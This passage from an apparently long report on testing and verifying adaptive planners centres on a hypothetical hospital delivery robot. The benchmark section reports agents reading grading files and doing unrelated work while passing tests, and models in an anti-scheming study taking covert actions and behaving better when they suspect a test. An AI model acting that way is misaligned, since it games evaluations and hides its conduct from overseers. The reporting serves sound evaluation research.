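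In their example, which is close to the delivery robot, a caregiver asks a robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18, and to bring water if needed. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that part of the plan. The corridor to room 12 is dim but still within the ODD, so the robot may use it at reduced speed. The verdict is always yes or no, which makes it easy to audit, but it depends on the robot's estimate of its surroundings. If nobody has told the robot about the procedure in room 15, the system will give it clear but incorrect permission to enter.

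*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary of a deployed agent as (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C). T is one of five autonomy tiers, O is the operational design domain (ODD), A⁺ and A⁻ are the permitted and prohibited classes of action, and C is the set of controls around the agent. The tier depends on evidence of how the agent is used, as well as on its settings. If a person must approve each important action, but the log shows that people approve everything at once without reading it, the agent moves to a more autonomous tier. A hospital could similarly check whether nurses read each destination before confirming it. The profile also lists the changes that void it, such as a new ODD, a class of action with worse consequences, or the loss of a critical control.

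*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines an "operational envelope" with five parts: permitted actions, the subject areas in which the agent may reason, safety properties, regulatory rules, and autonomy level. In the paper's experiment, language models used four methods to write 1,800 test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare, and a language model judged how many of 125 legal requirements the scenarios tested. Scenarios written from a structured description of each industry's rules covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built around invented user personas. Coverage was about 41% when the model was given only the agent's role and industry, and about 45% when it was given passages of text about the rules. The structured method's lead over these two was not statistically significant.

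The pilot tested a way of writing tests and did not check whether an envelope keeps an agent inside it. Tuan and Sanyal also propose blocking the release of any agent whose tests cover less than 95% of the applicable rules, which is far above the average coverage their best method achieved. Bensalem and colleagues' work is a position paper with several open problems, and Hsu and colleagues' is a working draft circulated for comment. The hospital could reasonably borrow the headings from all of them, but none yet provides evidence that a robot with a statement of its operating conditions has fewer accidents.

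### Deriving the conditions from data

Experts may not know how operating conditions interact, and a new kind of system may have no experts. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) from the German Aerospace Center derive the conditions from records of operation. Each recorded state, such as a combination of altitude and speed, becomes a point in a space with one axis per parameter. Around each point they place a bell-shaped score that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. The bells are wide where recorded points lie close together and narrow where a point is isolated.

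The scores a₁, a₂, … at a new state combine into a total of 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…, which increases with support from each neighbour but never exceeds 1. A state one bell-width from a single recorded point scores about 0.61, and a state at that distance from two points scores about 0.85. The state counts as inside the ODD if the total reaches a threshold. The team sets the threshold so that a chosen share of held-back records, such as 10%, falls outside. If engineers know of states that the ODD must exclude, the algorithm shrinks the nearby bells until the score at each excluded state is close to zero.

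The team tried the method on artificial examples and on data for two parts of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system under development, for which they already knew the correct ODD. They used 622,110 recorded states for the part that handles vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for the horizontal part, then tested the method on a million new states for each. More than 99% of the states it accepted were inside the ODD. But it accepted only 59% of the states inside the vertical ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal one, because the recorded states did not cover large parts of either.

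Such an ODD excludes conditions that the records lack, but it can include dangerous ones that they contain. Christensen and colleagues say that the method finds where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If the delivery robot spent six months carrying an unlocked drawer past confused patients without incident, the derived ODD would include that. The robot's learning would also distort the ODD, because a later version might exclude a safe corridor that the robot had learned to avoid. The method seems most useful for checking an ODD that experts have written, since it can reveal common conditions that they left out.

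### A statement for the hospital robot

The statement below is for the hypothetical hospital, and all its figures are illustrative. It is restrictive, so anything not listed in the second column is outside the operating conditions.

| Condition | Permitted | Excluded, for clarity | What detects a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 40 patient rooms, pharmacy, laboratory, linen store, connecting corridors and lifts | Operating theatres, isolation rooms | Robot's position on its map |
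| Floor | Dry; slope up to 3% | Wet floors, cables | Slope sensor; cleaners mark wet corridors as closed |
| Corridor | At least 1.2 m of free width | Anything narrower | Scanners |
| Hours | 06:00 to 22:00; half speed during visiting hours | Night | Clock |
| Network | Interruptions up to 10 seconds | Longer interruptions | Radio |
| Patients | Drawer may open in rooms outside 20 to 24 | Opening near confused patients | Map position; charge nurse updates the room list |
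| Tasks | Carry up to five items from a listed store to listed rooms | Emergencies, free-text requests | Request screen |
| Load | Linen, samples, sealed medicines; up to 20 kg in total | Controlled drugs; medicines that need refrigeration | Drawer scale; pharmacy label |
| Tools and data | Map, lift controls, delivery orders (read only) | Patient notes, changes to orders | Hospital access system |
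| Authority | Choose the route and the order of stops | Change a destination | Order system |
| Users | Nurses and pharmacists | Patients, visitors | Badge reader |

When the robot leaves its operating limits, it accepts no new tasks, locks its drawer, and goes to the nearest waiting bay if the route there is still within those limits. Otherwise it stops against the wall. In both cases it calls the ward, and a nurse collects the load.

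The robot can meet every condition in the statement and still deliver to a patient's old room if the order is out of date. The ban on changing destinations also keeps it from correcting the mistake. The hospital would have to add a condition that the drawer opens only after the wristband scan.

Most of the stated conditions also limit only one thing at a time. A robot carrying 20 kg on a 3% slope in a corridor 1.2 metres wide is at three limits at once, and it may not be able to stop for a visitor who steps out of a doorway. Christensen and colleagues distinguish the list of parameters and ranges from the relations among them, and only the rule about visiting hours states such a relation. Engineers should test combinations of limits before the hospital relies on the individual limits.

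Permitted tasks can also be unsafe in combination. For example, one nurse might have a sealed medicine sent from the pharmacy to a ward store, and another might later send it from there to a patient. Each delivery is acceptable, but no pharmacist has checked the order for that patient. Hsu and colleagues describe the same problem in groups of software agents, where one agent retrieves data, another builds a transaction and a third submits it, although no single agent could do all three.

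The robot relies on the cleaners and the charge nurse to detect some exits from its ODD, and both have other work to do. If the cleaners forget to close a wet corridor, or the charge nurse does not update the room list, the robot cannot detect that it has left its ODD. The exit rule also assumes that a nurse is free to respond. During a fire alarm, the nurses may be busy, and the nearest bay could be behind a closed fire door.

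The robot's internal state is also missing from the operational design domain (ODD). ISO 34503 has an annex on adding internal aspects to an ODD. For this robot, they should include the software version and the age of its corridor times.

### Whether the limits make the planner useless

One objection to a list of permitted tasks is that it removes the reason people buy a general planner, which is to handle tasks that nobody listed. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related trade-off in regulated settings, where giving an agent more autonomy narrows the range of workable actions.

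Limiting the delivery robot to carrying listed items between listed places is a smaller loss than it sounds. The robot still has to plan for nearly 79 million possible rounds and find another route when cleaners close a corridor, and a planner does both better than a fixed program. The objection is much stronger for a robot that takes typed requests through a language model, because its main attraction is that it can handle unforeseen requests.

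Defenders of operating limits can answer that the limits may widen as evidence grows. A hospital might begin by letting its robot carry only linen, add sealed medicines after a few months, and allow samples only when a nurse approves each trip, since closer supervision makes a wider range of tasks acceptable.

The answer works best for common tasks. Suppose the hospital wants 300 supervised deliveries of a new kind before it drops the supervision. At 40 deliveries a day, linen would reach 300 in eight days. Blood samples, at one delivery a day, would take 300 days, and the manufacturer would release about ten updates in that time. Unless engineers can show that an update does not affect samples, the count restarts at zero with each monthly update and never passes about 30. The linen deliveries provide little evidence about samples, because linen does not spoil or leak. For rare tasks, the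 hospital would need evidence from deliberate tests as well as from normal use.

When staff build their own agents on a platform, a single profile of the whole platform would be too broad to mean anything. Hsu and colleagues suggest instead that software enforce limits on what any agent built there can do. A hospital could let nurses type any request while limiting the robot's speed, the doors it can open and the records it can read. Hsu and colleagues state that such limits show only that an agent is contained, not that it does its work well.

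## Testing a planner whose tasks are not known in advance

The simplest way to test whether a robot takes the right item to the right room is to let it make deliveries and count the mistakes. When mistakes are rare, this takes a very long time, and an adaptive robot may change before it has made enough deliveries to give a reliable error rate.

### How many deliveries support a claim

Suppose each delivery goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others. A run of n correct deliveries then has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below p, an engineer needs a run so long that a robot with rate p would complete it with a probability of at most 1 − C. So (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, and taking logarithms gives

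n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

The table applies this at 95% confidence to the hypothetical hospital robot, which makes 100 deliveries a day.

| Claim about wrong deliveries | Correct deliveries needed in a row | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 days |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 30 days |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 300 days |
| Fewer than 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 8 years |

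If each monthly update resets the count, a version makes only about 3,000 deliveries, which supports a claim of at most one wrong delivery in 1,000. A robot at that limit would average one wrong delivery every ten days.

The test can also reject a good robot. A robot with a true mistake rate of one in 20,000 deliveries, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of making 29,956 deliveries without a mistake. A test that allows one mistake needs about 47,400 deliveries to support the same claim.

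Ten robots together make 1,000 deliveries a day, so they could complete 30,000 in a month, just before the next update. But pooling their results only makes sense if the robots behave alike. Suppose nine make no mistakes, while the tenth sends one delivery in 1,000 to the wrong room because of something it learned on its own wards. The average error rate for the group is one in 10,000, but patients in the tenth hospital face ten times that rate. Freezing the planners so that they stop learning makes pooling easier to defend, though the hospital buildings still differ.

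The formula also assumes that future deliveries resemble the tested ones. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that is tested on routine debugging for two weeks, after which its users adopt it for moving code between systems. If only the mix of tasks changes, analysts can reweight the results, but they can't learn about a kind of task that the experiment left out, however much data it produced. Rare tasks are nearly as hard to assess. If 30,000 clean deliveries include only 300 of blood samples, they support a claim only that the failure rate for samples is below about one in 100.

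Two papers from 1993 show how severe this limit is for life-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered targets such as one failure in a billion hours. By the formula above, a test would need about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. They also rejected the shortcut of running several separately written versions and multiplying their failure rates, because engineers cannot confirm to that standard that the versions fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* gave the rule of thumb that a system that has run for some time without failing has roughly an even chance of running as long again, if engineers know nothing else about it.

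A hospital robot does not need to be as reliable as an aircraft, and a second safeguard lowers the reliability that tests must demonstrate. If the robot goes to the wrong room once in 1,000 deliveries, and the wristband scan misses one wrong patient in 100, medicine reaches a wrong patient once in 100,000 deliveries. A month of deliveries and 299 trial scans would support the two figures separately. But multiplying them requires the failures to be independent, an assumption Butler and Finelli objected to. If the scanner gets its patient list from the same out-of-date record as the order, both will be wrong together.

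### What Waymo's mileage shows

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has probably the largest published safety record of any autonomous system in public use. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The comparison covers city streets in five metropolitan areas.

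The result depends on a fair benchmark. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and takes the human rate from police reports and mileage in the counties where it operates. It leaves out motorways and gives more weight to districts where its cars drive more. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. The method follows *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, in which Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied it to the first 56.7 million miles.

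Researchers at IIHS, which American car insurers fund, made their own comparison of Waymo and human drivers over about 50 million miles. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, they judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of 736 recorded automated-vehicle crashes to the police. On that basis, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below the human rate, and its injury crash rate was 81% below. The overall crash rate ranged from 76% below the human rate in Phoenix to 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's competitors do not publish their driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, so nobody can make the same comparison for them.

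Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who argues that aggregate dashboards can understate unusual cases and minor incidents. Other critics object that the human benchmark includes old cars without automatic emergency braking. Waymo points to a study of insurance claims, still under peer review, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021.

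For an adaptive system, how the analysis handles software versions matters more than any of this. Waymo pools all its driverless miles, whichever version drove them, because splitting them would reduce the comparison's statistical power. It adds that studies of emergency braking routinely pool several versions, and even several manufacturers. Waymo uses a separate process to decide whether each new version is safe enough to release, and the crash record later shows whether that process has worked so far.

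The reasoning is sound, but it leaves the safety of the newest version largely unmeasured. Waymo's figures to March 2026 imply about three serious crashes in 220.6 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 50. At the same rate, Waymo would be expected to have less than one serious crash in the 50 million miles it added by June, so the quarter's record would hardly show it if an update had doubled the risk. About 36 injury crashes would be likely in the same distance, so a large change in their number might be visible.

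The delivery robot will never come close to this mileage, and its tasks vary far more than a taxi's. The hospital also has no benchmark, because it would need to know how often porters take things to the wrong room, and a porter who notices and corrects the mistake may not report it.

### Searching for failures

Testers can find failures faster by looking for them in simulation than by waiting for them to occur. They can generate scenarios from the operating conditions and use a program to search for the most dangerous combinations.

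*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes how a genetic algorithm does this. For the hospital robot, the algorithm might start with 100 random scenarios, each a list of numbers for the load, the slope, the corridor width, and the position and speed of a visitor. It runs the robot in every scenario and scores each run by how close the robot came to the visitor. It keeps the scenarios where the robot came closest, combines and slightly alters them to make 100 new ones, and repeats the process. It records any scenario that ends in a collision for the engineers.

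A search that maximises only the number of failures may return a thousand versions of the same collision. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) instead sorted scenarios by how the policy behaved and kept the worst result for each type of behaviour. On three test problems, this method found more varied faults than a dedicated testing tool, with no more test runs. Variety is more useful to the engineer than a high failure count, because repeated failures from one fault need only one repair.

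Testers can also feed the policy false observations, such as a position reading that is off by 30 centimetres, and see whether small errors lead to dangerous actions. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (*Gimitest*, 2026) found no mature tool that combined this kind of adversarial test with search-based methods, so they built an open-source tool that supports both.

None of these methods measures how often the robot will fail on the wards. If a search finds 40 collisions in 10,000 runs, the failure rate is not one in 250, because the search favors scenarios likely to cause collisions. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the result depends on how the engineers described a scenario. If they left out wet floors, the search cannot find a skid caused by one. To estimate how often the remaining faults will cause failures, testers still need a representative sample.

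### An easier task as a test oracle

When a search finds a collision, someone has to decide whether the robot could have avoided it. If a visitor steps out 20 centimetres in front of a moving robot, the robot could not stop in time under any policy. To know which failures were avoidable, a tester would need to know what the best possible policy would have done. Testers don't have that policy, because if they did, they would install it instead of testing this one.

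Metamorphic testing compares several runs of the same program, so a tester can find faults without knowing the correct answers. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a program that computes factorials. A tester who does not know the factorial of 20 can still check that the program's answer for 21 is 21 times its answer for 20. If it is not, the program has a fault, though the tester may not know which answer is wrong.

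Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, found a way to apply this to policies. If a policy copes with a hard situation but fails in an easier version of it, the failure was avoidable. They prove this as follows. Let P(s) be the probability that the policy fails from situation s, and P\*(s) the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve there. The policy has a bug at s if P(s) > P\*(s). Nobody knows P\*, but situation t may be a relaxation of s, meaning that every policy for s has a counterpart for t that succeeds whenever the original does. It follows that P\*(t) ≤ P\*(s). If the tester now observes that the policy fails more often from t than from s, then

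P(t) > P(s) ≥ P\*(s) ≥ P\*(t),

so the policy has a bug at t.

Suppose the hospital robot hits something in 2% of runs through a corridor with three trolleys. An engineer removes one trolley, and the robot now hits something in 10% of runs. Some policy could keep the rate in the emptier corridor to 2% or less, so at least eight of the ten percentage points are due to flaws in the robot's policy. To detect this, the engineer only needs to know that fewer trolleys make a corridor easier, not how the robot should drive. The same test works with other changes that make the task easier, such as a later deadline or a fuller battery.

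Eniser and colleagues tested the idea on three simple games in which an agent has to avoid obstacles, using policies trained by reinforcement learning. Their program took random actions to reach new situations and kept those that differed most from the ones it already had. It then made up to 500 small changes to each, such as adding or removing an obstacle. It found thousands of distinct bugs, even in well-trained policies. The changes had to be small because a policy that can handle heavy traffic can nearly always handle an empty road, so comparing the two would rarely reveal a bug.

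The method needs only a simulator, but estimating two failure probabilities takes many runs. Eniser and colleagues therefore also used a quicker check, which fixes the simulator's random events and runs the policy once in each situation. If the policy fails only in the easier situation, it could have done better against those particular events, although its choice may still have been the best on average. In their games, most of the situations this check flagged were true bugs.

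A relaxation test misses faults that affect both versions equally. For example, a robot that takes medicine to a patient's old room will do so whether the corridor holds three trolleys or none. The engineer must also be right about which version is easier. If the robot uses a large cabinet to work out its position, removing the cabinet removes a landmark as well as an obstacle, and the corridor may become harder to navigate.

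Eniser and colleagues wrote their relaxations by hand, but Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, derived comparable relations automatically for planning with a domain model. Their oracles found bugs much faster than earlier ones that had to search for a better plan, and combining the two kinds worked best in almost every case. The automatically derived oracles would not suit a language-model planner that has no domain model.

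### From games to robots and language models

Work since 2025 has applied metamorphic relations to planners that follow instructions in ordinary language. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) looks for wasteful plans in a simulated household. In one case, a planner took 367 steps to reach a toilet. Adding an intermediate stop should not have shortened the trip, but the planner then took only 113 steps.

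The team used four relations of this kind on four planners. On average, 31.9% of the tests exposed a violation, with rates ranging from 18.7% to 67.2%. The program selected tests likely to reveal varied problems, so the average does not mean that a third of ordinary plans are wasteful. The tests measured efficiency, not safety, although an unnecessary tour of the wards delays medicine and takes the robot past more people.

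*Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) extends the approach to robots in which a single neural network turns camera images and an instruction into movements. It draws on reusable patterns from which testers can derive many specific relations. For software agents, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares the final state of the world. If two descriptions of a task should result in the same booked meeting, the agent passes only if both do, regardless of what it wrote or did along the way. The relations are easy to adapt to the hospital robot.

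| Change | What should follow | Relation from |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a trolley from the corridor | The robot fails no more often | Eniser and colleagues |
| Send the robot by way of the linen store | The trip gets no shorter | Wu and colleagues |
| Require it to stop beside the bed, not just inside the room | The trip gets no shorter | Wu and colleagues |
| Repaint the walls | The trip gets no shorter | Wu and colleagues |
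| Reword the nurse's request | The item ends up in the same place | *ReliabilityBench* |

A planner can satisfy all these relations and still be unsafe, because each is only a necessary condition. The last row is the most important for a robot that accepts typed requests, since nurses will phrase the same order in different ways.

### Repeating the same task

A language model may also act differently when it gets the same request twice, so one success is weak evidence that it will succeed again. A high average success rate can mislead too, because an agent that succeeds in 95% of independent trials has only a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. At 100 deliveries a day, the hospital robot would attempt eight in about two hours.

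The average also doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. One robot might fail on 5% of attempts at every order, and another might always fail on the same 5% of orders and never on the rest. Both score 95%, and both have a 66% chance of completing eight orders picked at random. But if a nurse sends the same order eight times, the second robot has a 95% chance of completing all eight. Its failures are also easier to deal with, because the hospital can identify and exclude those orders. Testers can only tell the two robots apart by repeating individual tasks.

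A few repetitions of a task are not enough to show that a planner rarely fails at it. By the formula at the start of this section, three successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 63%. To support a claim that the planner fails less than 5% of the time on one task, testers need 59 successes in a row.

An agent may also behave badly on tasks it passes every time. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) had software agents attempt 77 tasks three times each and recorded every program they ran, file they opened and outside computer they contacted. The recordings came from the operating system, so they did not depend on the agents' own logs. Among tasks where all three runs passed the benchmark's tests, 18% of cases included activity unrelated to the task. In 7% the agent read the files used for grading, and in 17% it did not use the guidance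 developers had supplied.

In one run, the agent had to identify invented references in a bibliography. Every lookup prescribed by the guidance failed, so the agent relied on suspicious-looking reference numbers and an inconclusive search of another database. It passed all nine tests. This workaround may have been sensible, and unrelated activity is not necessarily harmful, but a tester who saw only the final answer would not have known about either. For the hospital robot, the equivalent record would include every door it opened and every time its drawer unlocked, because the robot could deliver a medicine to the right room after its drawer had been open in the wrong one.

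### Why agent benchmarks can mislead

A hospital considering a robot with a language-model planner will probably see benchmark scores in the supplier's brochure, but these scores are least reliable for long tasks. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Few test tasks are that long, because each one takes skilled people days to write and check. If a benchmark has ten such tasks, one more success raises the score on them by ten percentage points.

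The tests themselves may be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems that AI companies long used to compare their models. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty test cases that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audited problems were 27.6% of the set, so at least 16% of the whole set was faulty, and a difference of a few points between two good models may have meant nothing. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores rather than lower them.

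Some models recognise tests and behave better in them. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information that a user needs. For OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

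The hospital robot's planner could behave differently in testing than on a real ward without being deceptive. A simulated ward with invented names and no visitors looks different from a real one, and a language model may respond to the difference. A planner that searches through a domain model would behave differently only if the simulator gave it different data, which is a reason to prefer this simpler kind of planner where it can do the job.

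### What to retest after each kind of change

Regression testing means repeating old tests after a change to see whether it has broken anything. Repeating every test takes a lot of time, so engineers select those that the change could affect. Which tests they select for the hospital robot depends on the kind of change.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Tests to add |
|---|---|---|
| New task: the first blood samples | Loading, unloading and handover | Scenarios with spills, delays and wrong labels; supervised deliveries of samples |
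| New surroundings: confused patients move to rooms 20 to 24 | Every scenario that enters or passes those rooms | A search for failures near those rooms |
| Learning: the robot has new corridor times | Choice of route and planning time, with the current times | Runs with every time at the bottom and at the top of its permitted range |
| Supplier update: a new planner | All simulated scenarios, including every failure found before | Relaxation tests in situations where the old and new plans differ |

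For conventional software, a tool can record which parts of the program each test runs. When a programmer changes one part, the tool selects the tests that used it. This method works poorly for planners. If an update lets a robot call lifts more quickly, the tool selects the tests whose plans used a lift. But the robot may now also take a lift on trips where it used to drive the long way round, and the tool would skip those tests. With a neural network, the tool selects every test, because every decision depends on most of the weights.

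A delivery robot can plan a trip much faster than it can drive it, so engineers can give a new version of its planner every old order, compare its plans with the old ones, and run full tests only where they differ. Suppose a hospital has records of 30,000 correct deliveries from the past 300 days, including the corridor times that the robot used for each. The new planner produces the same plan for 29,400 of these orders. If the wards, the hardware and the software that carries out the plans have not changed, those deliveries count as evidence for the new version too. The engineers have to examine the other 600, first in simulation and then in supervised trials if the differences matter.

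This removes much of the problem with monthly updates, since a small change no longer resets the count to zero. It does not help with orders that nobody has placed before, and it works less well for a language model that may produce a different plan each time. Engineers would have to run the model repeatedly on each order and compare the parts of the plans that affect safety, such as the rooms visited and the places where the drawer opens.

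Chou and colleagues describe shadow evaluation, in which a new model receives the same live requests as the old one but users see only the old one's responses. In the hospital, the new planner would plan every real delivery for a few weeks while the robot followed the old planner. Because the orders are real, the new planner would have fewer clues that it was being tested. But the comparison stops at the first action on which the planners disagree, because nobody can observe how the ward would have responded to a trip the robot did not make. Supervised trials on the ward would have to cover those cases.

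## Using formal verification on models, plans, planners and policies

A fault that occurs once in 100,000 deliveries would probably escape any test a hospital could afford. Formal verification might find it, because a proof also covers cases that no tester thought of. Engineers can verify the domain model, the planner's code and any learned policy before a nurse requests a delivery. They can also verify each plan, which exists for at least a few seconds before the robot acts on it. The effort required differs greatly among the four.

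### A proof about cruise control

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a safe distance behind the car in front. In *Adaptive Cruise Control*, Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011) proved that cars with such a controller never collide. The proof holds for any number of cars on any finite number of lanes, even while cars join, leave and change lanes.

It starts with two cars. Let x_f and v_f be the position and speed of the follower, and x_l and v_l those of the leader. In an emergency every car brakes with a deceleration between b and B. The follower is safely behind the leader if

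x_f + v_f²/2b < x_l + v_l²/2B.

The left side is the point where the follower would stop if its brakes were as weak as the model allows. The right side is where the leader would stop with the strongest brakes. The controller has to look further ahead than this, because up to ε seconds may pass before it gets new information. In that time the follower, accelerating at up to A, could travel εv_f + Aε²/2 and reach a speed of v_f + Aε. Adding the stopping distance from that higher speed gives the condition under which the car need not brake:

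x_f + v_f²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) < x_l + v_l²/2B.

If the condition fails, a moving car must brake. Suppose, for example, that both cars travel at 30 m/s, b is 5 m/s², B is 8 m/s² and A is 2 m/s². The follower then needs a gap of about 55 metres before it may accelerate freely if updates come every half second, and about 77 metres if they come every second. *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers* (Loos, Witmer and colleagues, 2013) later studied this trade-off. Allowing more time between updates makes it more likely that a wireless update arrives in time, but it lowers the acceleration that is provably safe.

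Loos and colleagues extended the two-car result to a whole lane and then to a highway. A car may enter a lane only if it would be safely behind the car in front and safely ahead of the car behind. Because the proof is modular, an engineer who changes the controller has to redo only the two-car proof.

The guarantee assumes a straight road, accurate updates within ε seconds, brakes that always achieve b, and drivers or controllers that all obey the rule. The team left sensor error and curved lanes to future work. A car might not achieve b on ice, in which case the theorem would not apply.

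This proof was possible because cruise control has a fixed function. Its designers could write "no collision" as an inequality between positions and speeds before the car was sold, and that inequality means the same on every trip. The proof also holds for any acceleration the controller picks within the permitted range, so a learning program could make the choice. Much the same reasoning could keep a hospital robot from hitting a bed that a porter is pushing ahead of it, but no inequality between positions and speeds can express that a medicine has reached the right patient.

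### Checking the domain model

The usual way to verify a domain model is model checking. A model checker explores every state that a system can reach (Menzies and Pecheur, 2004, *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*). If some sequence of steps violates the required property, the checker returns that sequence as a counterexample.

Engineers would want to know whether the hospital robot can reach every permitted goal, whether it can get stuck, and whether it can reach an unsafe state. The three-action model from the start of the report is small enough to search completely. The robot can be in 44 places (40 rooms, a pharmacy, a laboratory, a linen store and a charging point) and a single item can be in 45, counting the drawer, so the model has 1,980 states.

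Suppose an engineer adds a battery to this model. Driving now requires charge, and charging requires the robot to be at its charging point. The model checker finds a deadlock, in which the robot has driven until its battery is flat and no action can help. The engineer can fix this by adding a precondition that the robot must keep enough charge to return. The same search would show whether the model allows the drawer to open in rooms 20 to 24.

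A property can also hold for the wrong reason. If a mistake in the model prevents the robot from ever moving, then "the drawer is locked whenever the robot moves" is true, and the model checker will confirm it. Engineers should also check that the robot can move.

In *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system*, Cesta, Finzi and colleagues (2010) applied model checking to a planner for Mars Express, a European spacecraft orbiting Mars. They could check, for example, that the spacecraft always transmits to Earth at some point after a scientific observation. But the planner's developers had put some rules outside the domain model. The rule that maintenance periods must be two to five orbits apart was in the search program, so checking the domain model alone could not cover it. The team also verified the finished plans.

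Model checkers can also raise false alarms. In *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, Shrinah and Eder (2018) point out that a checker that ignores the goal may return a counterexample that no sound planner would produce. For example, a sequence that strands the robot with a flat battery delivers nothing, so it is not a plan for any delivery. They build the goal into the search so that the checker reports only sequences that a sound planner could return.

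This helps less when users set the goals after release, because engineers have to repeat the check for every goal. They could do that for a robot that carries listed items to 40 rooms, but not for one that accepts goals as free text. Some of the discarded alarms are also worth rechecking, because a robot may start a good plan, meet a closed corridor, and drain its battery looking for another route.

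The main technical obstacle is the number of states, which can grow exponentially with the size of the model. A domain model with 60 yes-or-no facts, such as whether each door is open, allows 2⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁸. A computer that examined a million a second would need more than 36,000 years to examine them all. Not all of these states are reachable, and model checkers have ways to avoid visiting each one separately, but engineers often still have to simplify the model. Menzies and Pecheur divide the work into writing the model and its properties, running the checker, and rewriting the model until the check finishes with a useful result. Writing the model is easier for planning systems because their domain models are already abstract descriptions.

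Formal verification cannot make a domain model match the building it describes. Cesta and colleagues warn that if the model is wrong, the plans will be correct for the model but useless in the real world.

### Remote Agent and the program that carries out the plan

Even with a good domain model, another program has to carry out the plan. In May 1999 NASA gave an AI system called Remote Agent control of Deep Space 1, a probe then about 60 million miles from Earth. Remote Agent had a planner, an Executive that carried out the plans, and a diagnosis program that looked for faults.

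A team at NASA Ames checked part of the Executive two years before the flight, as Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. The Executive ran several tasks at once, so a task that needed the camera to stay on had to lock that condition in a table to prevent other tasks from turning the camera off. A background program compared the table with the actual state of the spacecraft and interrupted the affected tasks if a locked condition failed.

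The team reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a model of 500 lines and stated two requirements. Each task had to release its locks before it ended, and if a locked condition failed, every task that relied on it had to stop. The model checker led them to five errors, four of which violated these requirements. In one, the background program missed any event that arrived after it had checked for new events and found none, but before it went to sleep. Writing the model took about 12 person-weeks, whereas a run of the checker typically took 20 seconds or less.

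In flight, Remote Agent worked for about 20 hours before its Executive stopped, with two tasks each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was the same pattern of error, in code written after the 1997 check. More than 300 hours of system testing had not revealed it because it depended on unlikely timing. The most realistic tests were also scarce. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that they could run only ten in four weeks on one of the high-fidelity testbeds.

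The mission team found the fault that afternoon and completed the remaining objectives in a six-hour run later in the week. Meanwhile, the Ames team tried to find the fault independently over a weekend. Some members picked out about 700 lines of suspicious code, and others modelled it and found the deadlock with a model checker. The result was impressive, though several of them recognised the pattern from 1997.

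The 1997 check was a trial of the method, and the team never had the resources to verify the whole Executive. The results were correct for the code that the check covered. A hospital whose supplier describes a robot as "formally verified" should therefore ask which parts and which version the supplier verified, especially if a new version arrives every month.

### Checking a finished plan

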